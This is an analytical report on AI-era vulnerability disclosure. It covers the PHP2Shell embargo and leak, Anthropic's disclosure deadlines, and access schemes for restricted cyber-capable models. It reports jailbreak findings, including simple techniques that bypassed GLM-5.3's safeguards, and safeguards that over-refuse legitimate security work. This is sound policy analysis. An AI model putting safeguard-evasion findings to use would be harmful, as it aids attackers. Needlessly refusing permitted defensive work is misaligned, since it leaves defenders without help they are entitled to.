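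Project Zero has long encouraged other researchers to set deadlines. It has also acknowledged that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. A 30-day window could have the same effect. A maintainer with one severe flaw from Anthropic and another from OpenAI has good reason to start with Anthropic's, even if OpenAI's is more dangerous. Other finders might then shorten their windows to get attention. Project Zero hoped that if more finders set deadlines, vendors would invest enough to handle every important report, but a volunteer project may not have the resources to do so.

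### Thirty days' notice on overdue reports

Anthropic has not always enforced its existing deadline. When it announced the new rules on 16 November, it said that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported were still private after their 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers 30 more days and will then publish the reports on its dashboard, in line with the policy that starts on 1 January 2027. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

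Anthropic did not say how many flaws this involves. But all 455 reports of that severity that were unpatched in May were more than 90 days old by mid-November, so any still unfixed and unpublished would be overdue.

The notice is fair to maintainers who saw the old deadline pass without consequences and may have assumed that Anthropic would keep waiting. But deadlines speed up repairs only if vendors expect the finder to keep them. By its own count, Project Zero had extended its deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, which took 216 days. If Anthropic waives the new deadlines as often as it seems to have waived the old one, maintainers will have little reason to treat 30 days differently from 90.

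Enforcing the deadline on every overdue flaw at once would also be dangerous. Anthropic may have hundreds of these flaws, and AI models can now do much of the skilled work of exploiting them. Project Zero argued that publishing unfixed flaws does not meaningfully help attackers, but it was describing a small number of flaws that took considerable skill to exploit. Anthropic could reduce the risk by starting with flaws that users can avoid by changing a setting, since a warning would help those users even without a patch.

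## Coordinating a secret fix among many organisations: the PHP flaws of 2026

PHP's maintainers took 71 days to release a fix for a critical flaw that the security firm Calif reported to them on 11 August 2026. Under the rules Anthropic will use from January 2027, the deadline for such a flaw would have been 10 September, or 24 September with an extension, unless Anthropic had agreed to a longer timetable. The repair was difficult, and nearly 100 companies had to prepare for it while keeping the flaw secret.

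*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) cites an estimate that PHP runs 69.7% of the sites whose server-side language is known. The PHP project publishes only source code, and most users get PHP from a Linux distribution such as Debian or Red Hat, a ready-made software image, or the company that hosts their site. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explains that a fix has to pass through these suppliers before it reaches a server. Releasing a fix without warning lets attackers study it while distributors are still packaging it, but any distributor warned in advance can leak the secret.

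### A suspected flaw in 2024

The name PHP2Shell covers two related flaws. One could corrupt memory when a web request reached its memory limit at the wrong moment, and the other could leave old data in use after a fatal error. Under the right conditions, either flaw let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's security team gave them a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

The fullest account is the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). A core developer found the first signs of the memory flaw in 2024 while fixing another problem reported in an outside audit. The developers suspected that an attack was possible, but nobody found a way to carry one out, and they prioritised problems with clearer consequences.

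The security team considered several repairs, but each risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to overload servers, or forcing changes to many third-party extensions. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the decision process and a lack of resources.

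Ferreira (2026) writes in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers knew about the flaw. They did know about the underlying memory problem, but the Foundation says nobody had a working attack. The developers had found the problem themselves, so no outside finder was holding them to a deadline.

### Two months of secret repair

Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had worked with Alpha-Omega to scan PHP using Claude Mythos. It then got PHP into OpenAI's Patch the Planet, and Calif began an audit on 30 July. Twelve days later, Calif reported a working attack on the memory flaw, which it had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Dusch recalls that Calif asked for an urgent meeting and showed the team a minimal exploit.

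OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day. The cloud security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, so three organisations had found the fault within two weeks. However, Calif and OpenAI were both working within Patch the Planet, so it is not surprising that they were searching the same code at the same time. OpenAI reported more ways to attack the fault on 18 September.

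From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. Dusch said three developers, whom the Foundation pays full-time, did most of the work in PHP's C code. The same mistake could occur in many places, and he said that missing one would mean another release. The team also helped coordinate fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports.

### Who did what

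OpenAI says it "led a coalition" of maintainers, researchers and security providers, but also that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The participants describe the division of work as follows.

| Party | Part in the response |
|---|---|
| Calif | Audited PHP and reported the first working attack |
| OpenAI | Supplied the model, reported the same fault independently, found more ways to attack it, and contacted large cloud hosts and governments |
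| Wiz | Found both flaws independently, according to OpenAI, and helped contact cloud hosts |
| PHP's security team and the Foundation | Chose and wrote the fixes, set the release date and coordinated the distributors |
| Cloudflare and other firewall companies | Prepared rules to block attacks on sites that had not installed the patch |
| Governments | Received early notice and published warnings |

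OpenAI's claim that it led the effort is more accurate for the outreach than for the repair. OpenAI and Wiz could reach some large cloud hosts where PHP's team had no direct contacts. But PHP's team made the difficult technical decisions, and the Foundation says several people could not have worked on the problem full-time without its funding.

OpenAI and its partners also contacted three US government bodies: the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the Office of the National Cyber Director and CISA. On 21 October, the day of the release, CISA published an alert urging immediate patching.

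According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The available evidence supports this, since the earliest known attempt to exploit them came 67 days after Calif's report. But a person had noticed the memory problem two years earlier. The AI-assisted audit contributed a working attack, which ended the argument over whether the problem was urgent.

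### The secret gets out

The team planned to release the patches on 22 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Whoever made the attempt may have heard about the flaws privately or found them independently. The attempt could also have been a researcher's test.

On 20 October, at around 15:00 UTC, the two CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. It decided against releasing the patches immediately because distributors were still packaging them and many users would have had no easy way to update.

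Around 20:00, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread. The Foundation said the video revealed more about the flaws and sped up other people's work on exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

Chainguard, a security company that distributes ready-built software images, published images containing the fix at 07:41 the next morning. PHP's own release followed at 13:40, according to a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). That was 20 minutes before the announced time. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after the date changed. According to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026), Daniel Scherzer, who works for the Foundation,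 pushed the final code changes at 6:30 in the morning on four hours' sleep.

### The forum post

Poireault traces the leak to a post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The post, since deleted, gave the CVE numbers and said that both flaws allowed attackers to take over servers running PHP versions as old as PHP 5. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the two numbers were due for disclosure.

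The post wrongly gave the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2, and the Foundation said the leaked information had the wrong release time. But the date in the post, 22 October, was the planned date until the leak forced the team to change it.

It is unclear how the poster learned of the flaws, or whether they had agreed to keep them secret. The post may not have been the first leak. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says news had started to get out by 19 October.

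The best argument for the post is the warning it gave ordinary site owners, which close to 100 vendors already had. Site owners got almost a day to prepare. CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published emergency advice. But the post offered no patch or workaround, and attackers could learn from it which software to search and what kind of flaw to look for. Distributors also lost a day of preparation. An official notice from PHP could have given site owners the same warning once the packages were ready.

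### Chainguard's early release

The Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding "weeks of work by many parties". Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its users could update as soon as the flaws became public. It published early, which let attackers study the fix while everyone else was still waiting for it.

Lorenc, who had defended Google's public deadlines during the FFmpeg dispute, apologised for the stress he had caused but stood by the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out his account. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw itself by giving a frontier AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The company received the full details on Saturday and helped test the fixes.

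Lorenc says that by Tuesday night several security vendors in the group had confirmed exploits in the wild. He decided to release the images after a video call with other researchers. His reasons were that Chainguard had found and exploited the flaw easily, much was already public, and attacks had begun. He says the disclosure guidelines allowed an early release in those circumstances, and that anyone could use the images, including non-customers.

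Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that nobody had confirmed an exploit. He said the vendors had reported people "probing, trying to exploit", but no successful attack had been reported by the time PHP released the patches. He also said Chainguard acted without any communication with the PHP team. Lorenc says he notified the group immediately after deciding. Both could be right if Lorenc told other members of the group but not the PHP team, or told them only once the decision was final.

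The timeline partly supports Lorenc. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several companies saw attempts to exploit the two flaws before the patches came out. Barnes, who publishes news for PHP developers, argues that probing cannot justify breaking an embargo because someone is always probing. That is true of routine scans, but attempts aimed at an unpublished flaw suggest that attackers already know about it. Calif's video had also revealed some details.

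But the timeline does not support Lorenc's claim of confirmed working exploits, and Chainguard gained only about six hours for its users. Under PHP's public notice, only the PHP team could decide to release early, if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared. The team had repeatedly reviewed the embargo and chosen to wait for the other distributors. Chainguard was wrong to overrule the team for such a small gain. There is no public evidence that attackers used Chainguard's images during those six hours, so the known harm is the extra risk and the strain on the people finishing the release.

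The dispute also exposed a gap in the agreement. Participants disagreed about whether failed attempts counted as exploitation, and a company outside the PHP team believed it could act on its own interpretation. Common tools do little to prevent such disagreements. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) notes that GitHub's private advisories have no field for an embargo or disclosure date, so maintainers and reporters have to agree on the timing themselves.

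### After the patches

Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many did so before the patches arrived. CERT-EU had advised organisations to consider isolating applications they could not patch immediately. Taking the sites offline kept attackers out but also left the public without access to them.

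Other sites remained exposed. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 (15%) used versions that the project no longer updates. Cisco's Talos security team estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

False alarms added to the confusion. Dusch checked several exploit demonstrations circulating on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

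On 23 October, two days after the patches, the PHP team published a warning about a related flaw in the feature that tracks file upload progress. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. The team therefore told users to switch off the feature and left the fix for a routine release. Anyone who had applied all the protections recommended on 21 October had already switched it off.

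This was a reasonable alternative to another embargo, since users could protect themselves without a patch. But they had to wait almost four weeks for the fix. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that it was due in a set of critical updates in November.

PHP patched seven critical flaws on 19 November. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them resulted from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. By then attackers had moved beyond probing. Ferreira reported on 4 November that a new exploit combining several flaws was damaging servers.

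### OpenAI's five-stage plan

OpenAI used the PHP case to propose a general process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix.
2. Affected organisations get a head start on preparing updates and other protections.
3. Governments join the response.
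4. Maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators once the plans are settled.
5. After the release, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install the patch.

OpenAI's plan calls for frontier models to search for related flaws and ways around the patch during the repair. PHP's second patch in November suggests that such a search can still miss something. The longer delay came earlier, when the maintainers could not choose between imperfect repairs. The plan would have the group reconsider its timetable if work stalls, but a new date does not settle a technical disagreement. The PHP security team's move towards majority decisions addresses that problem more directly.

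The head start worked well for firewall companies, which could prepare rules before release day. It was riskier for distributors, because a firewall company may need only a description of an attack, but a distributor needs the patch itself and can then publish it early, as Chainguard did. The distributors were also poorly prepared for a leak, since they were still packaging the fix two days before the planned release. Having packages ready earlier would have helped, but would also have meant sharing the patch for longer before release.

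Early notice to a few national agencies could not get every public server patched, and European governments still had to take servers offline, disrupting public services. The breaches the Foundation described in its statement came from companies, so the case provides little evidence of how well governments keep such secrets. But any government that carries out hacking operations could use an unpatched flaw in most of the world's websites. An agency that only needs to prepare a public warning could receive the severity and release date without a working exploit.

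OpenAI wants maintainers to control when more people are told about a flaw. By Lorenc's account, Chainguard heard from a researcher that something was coming the day before it received the details, and that hint was enough to find the flaw. A process that controls only the formal briefing would miss this kind of leak. Amazon recorded its first exploitation attempt the next day. Nothing public connects the two events, but both happened in the final week, when more people knew about the flaws.

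It is difficult to help operators after a release when they do not know what software they run. InfoQ reports that operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the update had worked. Machines running unsupported versions are even harder to fix. OpenAI has asked for ideas on fixing old packages. It has also asked whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to repair systems they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. It imagines a permanent system that would scan the whole internet and warn site owners or patch their systems automatically.

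A company that has lost the password to its own server could reasonably exploit a flaw in the server to patch it. Patching strangers' servers is much riskier, because an update can break a site and the owner may not know who changed it.

### Three tests for early notice

Under OpenAI's plan, the choice of whom to tell early depends on whether an organisation protects others, how much time it needs, and whether it can handle sensitive information. Comparable organisations should get the same treatment, and the maintainers make the final decision.

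Cloudflare passes the first test easily, since one new rule can protect many sites that have not yet installed a patch. Distributors pass the first two tests because their users depend on them and packaging takes time. Chainguard looked like a suitable recipient for the same reasons, and it had helped test the fixes. The third test is the hardest to apply because an organisation's record may not show how it will behave once a secret starts to leak.

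The tests also cannot exclude the people who found the flaw. Calif had a working attack before the PHP team did, and its video revealed more than the forum post. Maintainers can still ask finders not to post demonstrations on public accounts until the release.

Small organisations may do badly under these tests. A volunteer who packages PHP for many users may need more notice than a large cloud host, but has no security department to vouch for them. The PHP team also relied on OpenAI and Wiz to reach the large hosts, so OpenAI and Wiz had some influence over who heard early, although the maintainers had the final say. A published list of which organisations were told, and when, would let others check after the release whether the maintainers had treated comparable organisations equally.

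### Why large embargoes leak

A secret shared with enough organisations is likely to leak, even if each one is careful. Suppose a project tells *n* organisations about a flaw, and each has a probability *p* of leaking it before the release. If they act independently, the embargo holds with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Chance that each organisation leaks | 10 told | 50 told | 100 told |
|---|---|---|---|
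| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Adermann put the number of vendors in the PHP embargo at close to 100. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the secret would get out almost two times in three. For a 90% chance of keeping the secret, each vendor could leak only about once in 950 embargoes.

Organisations do not act independently, because they hear the same rumours and talk to each other, so one leak makes others more likely. Suppose nobody leaks in nine embargoes out of ten, but in the tenth a rumour spreads and each of 100 organisations has a 10% chance of leaking. Each organisation's overall chance of leaking is still 1%, but the embargo now holds about 90% of the time, compared with 37% in the table. When it fails, about ten organisations leak at once. The PHP embargo failed in a similar way.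 Chainguard published after the CVE numbers and the video had come out, and Lorenc cited the earlier leaks as one of his reasons.

The risk also varies between organisations, and one careless organisation can add more risk than dozens of careful ones. If 99 organisations each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the embargo has a 72% chance of holding. Leaving out the risky one raises this to 91%. Counting organisations can also understate the risk, because several people in each may know the secret. If five people at each of 100 companies know it, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the embargo has only a 61% chance of holding.

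The formula also ignores how long each organisation has to keep the secret. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking each day, telling 100 organisations at the start of a 71-day repair gives a 49% chance that none leaks before the release. Telling ten at the start and the other 90 five days before the release raises that chance to 89%. This is the best argument for OpenAI's staged approach, although those 90 organisations would have only five days to prepare.

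An embargo can also fail without a leak if someone else finds the flaw. At a rediscovery rate of 50% a year, the chance of this over 71 days would be 13%. The PHP flaw was much easier to find than this rate implies, at least for people who knew where to look. If a frontier model can find a flaw overnight from a hint that names only the software, members of an embargo have to hide that a fix is coming as well as the details.

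More of these embargoes are likely. OpenAI says the PHP flaws are among several significant vulnerabilities it is working to fix, and it expects the number to rise sharply in the coming months. Many of the same distributors and cloud hosts would have to keep those vulnerabilities secret too. If each embargo independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that the next ten would all hold would be about 35%.

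## Deciding who may use restricted vulnerability-finding models

Chainguard found the PHP flaw overnight with a frontier AI model and a basic prompt. An attacker with the same model and the same hint could have found it, and would not have told PHP's maintainers. This risk is the main reason AI developers restrict their strongest flaw-finding models. An attacker's request to the model can look the same as a defender's, because attackers build exploits to break in and defenders build them to prove that a flaw is real or that a patch works.

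The latest models are also very good at breaking into computer networks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that with their safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

An AI developer can block risky requests by default and loosen the blocks for users it has vetted. It can also give customers a model's findings without letting them instruct the model directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now combine these methods.

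### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Many supply power, water, healthcare or communications, or maintain code that other organisations rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

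Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The Financial Times identified 14 of the countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists them. They include Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, but none are in Africa or Latin America.

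Anthropic worked with its existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government on the expansion, but its announcement did not explain how an organisation could apply or challenge a refusal. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Lobbying favours those that already have contacts at the company. The lead developer of curl was offered access through the Linux Foundation but waited so long for it that someone else ran the scan for him.

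Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools. With about 200 members, Glasswing reached at most one in a thousand of them.

### Sharing findings outside Glasswing

Glasswing's partners had a good reason to ask for the confidentiality terms that at first kept findings inside the programme, since a list of unfixed flaws in a company's products would help anyone who wanted to attack it. But the terms could stop a partner from warning another company that used the same faulty component. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the terms were part of the partners' agreements with Anthropic rather than a separate non-disclosure agreement.

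Anthropic loosened Project Glasswing's terms for sharing Mythos findings in May 2026. Regulators had privately pressed for the findings to reach more people, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Members may now inform other companies' security teams, industry bodies and the press, as well as regulators, maintainers and the public. They must still allow reasonable time for a patch and withhold details that attackers could use. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured so that key information could be shared broadly.

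The new terms let members share their findings but do not appear to require them to. A company outside Glasswing still depends on a member choosing to warn it, and it cannot use the model to search its own code.

### Banks and regulators outside the United States

The US bank JPMorgan was among Glasswing's first partners, but most foreign banks and their regulators had to ask for information. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The Next Web reported that by mid-May Anthropic was preparing to tell the board what Mythos had found in financial infrastructure. UK banks had received a separate briefing earlier that month. The European Central Bank, Australia's markets regulator and several Asian regulators were monitoring the situation.

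A bank can learn from a briefing which products to worry about, but much of its software is its own, and nobody outside the bank can search that code for vulnerabilities. The bank needs the model, or a service that uses it, to do that search.

Some foreign authorities got access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, joined Glasswing in the June expansion. SiliconANGLE also reported that OpenAI signed access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions in the month before 22 June.

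The US government can interrupt this access. In June, soon after Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both. Anthropic complied, and by 21 August it was offering Mythos 5 again. A foreign bank or regulator that relies on one of these models therefore needs continued approval from both the US government and Anthropic.

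### One model, two versions

*Behold Mythos!* explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different limits. Anthropic released Fable to the public with safeguards that redirect some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It restricted Mythos to approved users. Anthropic told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable's safeguards would block some legitimate security work. Later versions keep the same split.

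This lets the public use the model for ordinary coding without waiting for Anthropic to vet everyone. But the safeguards have to recognise a dangerous request from its content, and a maintainer who wants to confirm a reported flaw may ask for the same exploit as an attacker.

In August, Anthropic started offering Mythos's findings to customers who could not use the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security, the company's scanning product for business customers, would run on Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but cannot ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products on similar terms.

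Anthropic argues that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk than one who can steer the model. This is probably right, but a list of unfixed flaws is still useful to an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source library into their own repository, so Anthropic would need to check what customers scan as well as who they are.

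### Who can apply for direct access

Anthropic and OpenAI also run schemes that accept applications. This is how they compare with Glasswing in late 2026:

| | Project Glasswing | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Trusted Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations that Anthropic selects | Organisations, and individuals in the lowest tier | Organisations and governments, and individuals in the lower tier |
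| Who decides | Anthropic, in consultation with the US government | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier | OpenAI |
| Main criteria | The harm an attack could do, and the member's own security | Identity, type of work, security controls and who the work is for | Identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen security more widely |
| Monitoring | Members are moving to the highest tier of the Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic keeps usage data by default, and people review automated alerts | OpenAI monitors use and requires hardware security keys for individual accounts |
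| After a refusal | No appeal in the announcements | A new application after seven days | No appeal in the published guide |

Google does not appear to have published a comparable scheme for its own models, although it is a member of Glasswing.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, all of which have included Mythos models since October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the Defense Access tier covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply if they have a paid Claude subscription and a government photo ID, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The identity check may put off maintainers who work under a pseudonym.

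Red Team Access also allows users to develop exploits and run authorised attacks to test a system. Only organisations can apply, and each is limited to 75 users. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent CVE credit in its own name. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply evidence of recent client work. This second route admits small firms but excludes new ones, however skilled. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns that high demand is causing delays.

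Specialized Access is for tests of systems such as power grids and flight software. Each organisation can have up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government and sets no target time for a decision. It is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier without asking them to reapply for the models they already use.

In October, under an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic could turn down an organisation if it was unable to verify who the organisation was or judged that the organisation's main business was not defence. Anthropic also considered the laws where the organisation operated and whether someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers got extra scrutiny because they might pass on or repurpose the model's capabilities.

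These concerns are sensible, but an applicant cannot tell how Anthropic weighs them. Anthropic might reject a security firm because its country has broad surveillance laws, which the firm cannot change. Reapplying helps if the applicant has better evidence, but Anthropic still makes the decision. The company can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

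In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Graham Helton compares the scheme to the checks that banks run on customers. A bank learns what is normal for a customer so that it can notice unusual activity. Helton objects that Anthropic similarly flags users who stand out by doing something potentially malicious. Such activity is normal work for professionals who test defences by attacking them. The new tiers partly address this objection by allowing different work in each, but Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted tasks.

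### OpenAI's Trusted Access

OpenAI launched its scheme in February 2026, two months before Glasswing (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it added higher tiers and a model with fewer restrictions, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes the scheme's aim as giving access to legitimate defenders of all sizes through objective criteria and identity checks. At the time, the scheme was much more open than Glasswing.

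The scheme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, and has two tiers. The Blue tier is for defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. The Red tier is for advanced security testing and vulnerability research, and gives access to OpenAI's specialised cyber models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with access through the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through the Red tier, completed 95.0%. The test deliberately used requests that the general model tends to refuse, so the results are weak evidence of how Blue performs on the everyday defensive work it is for. But they explain why testers might find Blue inadequate. Axios'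 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across AI developers' models.

Access to the newest models is narrower. OpenAI currently keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra unless the user has Red access, which individuals cannot apply for. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. Independent researchers therefore get more access from Anthropic, which includes Mythos 5.2 in Defense Access, though only for defensive work.

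OpenAI says that buying its products does not guarantee approval. But one of its criteria is an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This could favour a security company with thousands of customers over a hospital that needs to protect only itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict resale, because customers could otherwise pass access to people the companies have not vetted. OpenAI bans Daybreak users from reselling their access, sharing it, or building it into a product for customers. Security vendors can do so only through a separate partner programme, whose first members included Accenture, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic approves each outside service separately. Its approved partners can use Claude to do security work for a customer, but the customer cannot prompt the model or see its raw output.

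These rules make misuse easier to trace. They also mean that a small hospital that wants to benefit from a restricted model will often have to pay a larger company that has access.

### How long the head start lasted

The main argument for selective access is that defenders can fix software before attackers get a similar model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another AI company would need six to 18 months to release a similar model.

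OpenAI took less than a month to release a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that AISI tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three, a difference too small to show which was better. But OpenAI could still block requests and ban users, so its release did not give every attacker the same capabilities.

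An open-weight model is harder to control because its developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. The time until an open-weight model catches up with the restricted one is therefore a better measure of the head start.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model that was almost seven months older. AISI considered the longer tests weaker evidence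 because it had fewer of them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, closed most of the remaining gap. When the company announced it on 14 August, it said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected partners got access first, much as in Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

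Anthropic researchers then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

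If Z.ai published the weights on schedule, on 28 August, the head start depended heavily on when each group of defenders got access:

| Defenders | Access to a Mythos model | Time before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members | 7 April | 143 days |
| Members added in June | From 2 June | At most 87 days |
| Claude Security customers (results only) | 21 August | 7 days |
| Cyber Verification Program users | October | None, as access came over a month later |

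The first members had nearly five months to find and fix flaws before the weights came out, which is less than the shortest estimate Anthropic gave in April. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative took a median of 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw. At that pace, a first member would have had to find a flaw within about three to seven weeks to fix it in time, and a member that joined in June would have been too late even if it found the flaw on its first day.

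Some members worked much faster. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of that severity. So the head start, though short, was valuable to companies that could repair their own code.

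The head start was probably shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In June, about ten weeks after Glasswing began, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 had already matched Mythos at finding bugs. Mythos Preview's large advance was in writing exploits. Epoch AI estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend, based on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Open-weight models usually trail by four to seven months, so one would have been expected to match it after 11 to 14 months. GLM-5.3 apparently did so in less than half that time.

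Even if a model matches another on tests, attackers may not immediately use it well. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. He argued that this weakened the case for banning open models. This evidence is limited because victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and attacks can take longer than a month to come to light. Defenders can also use GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission.

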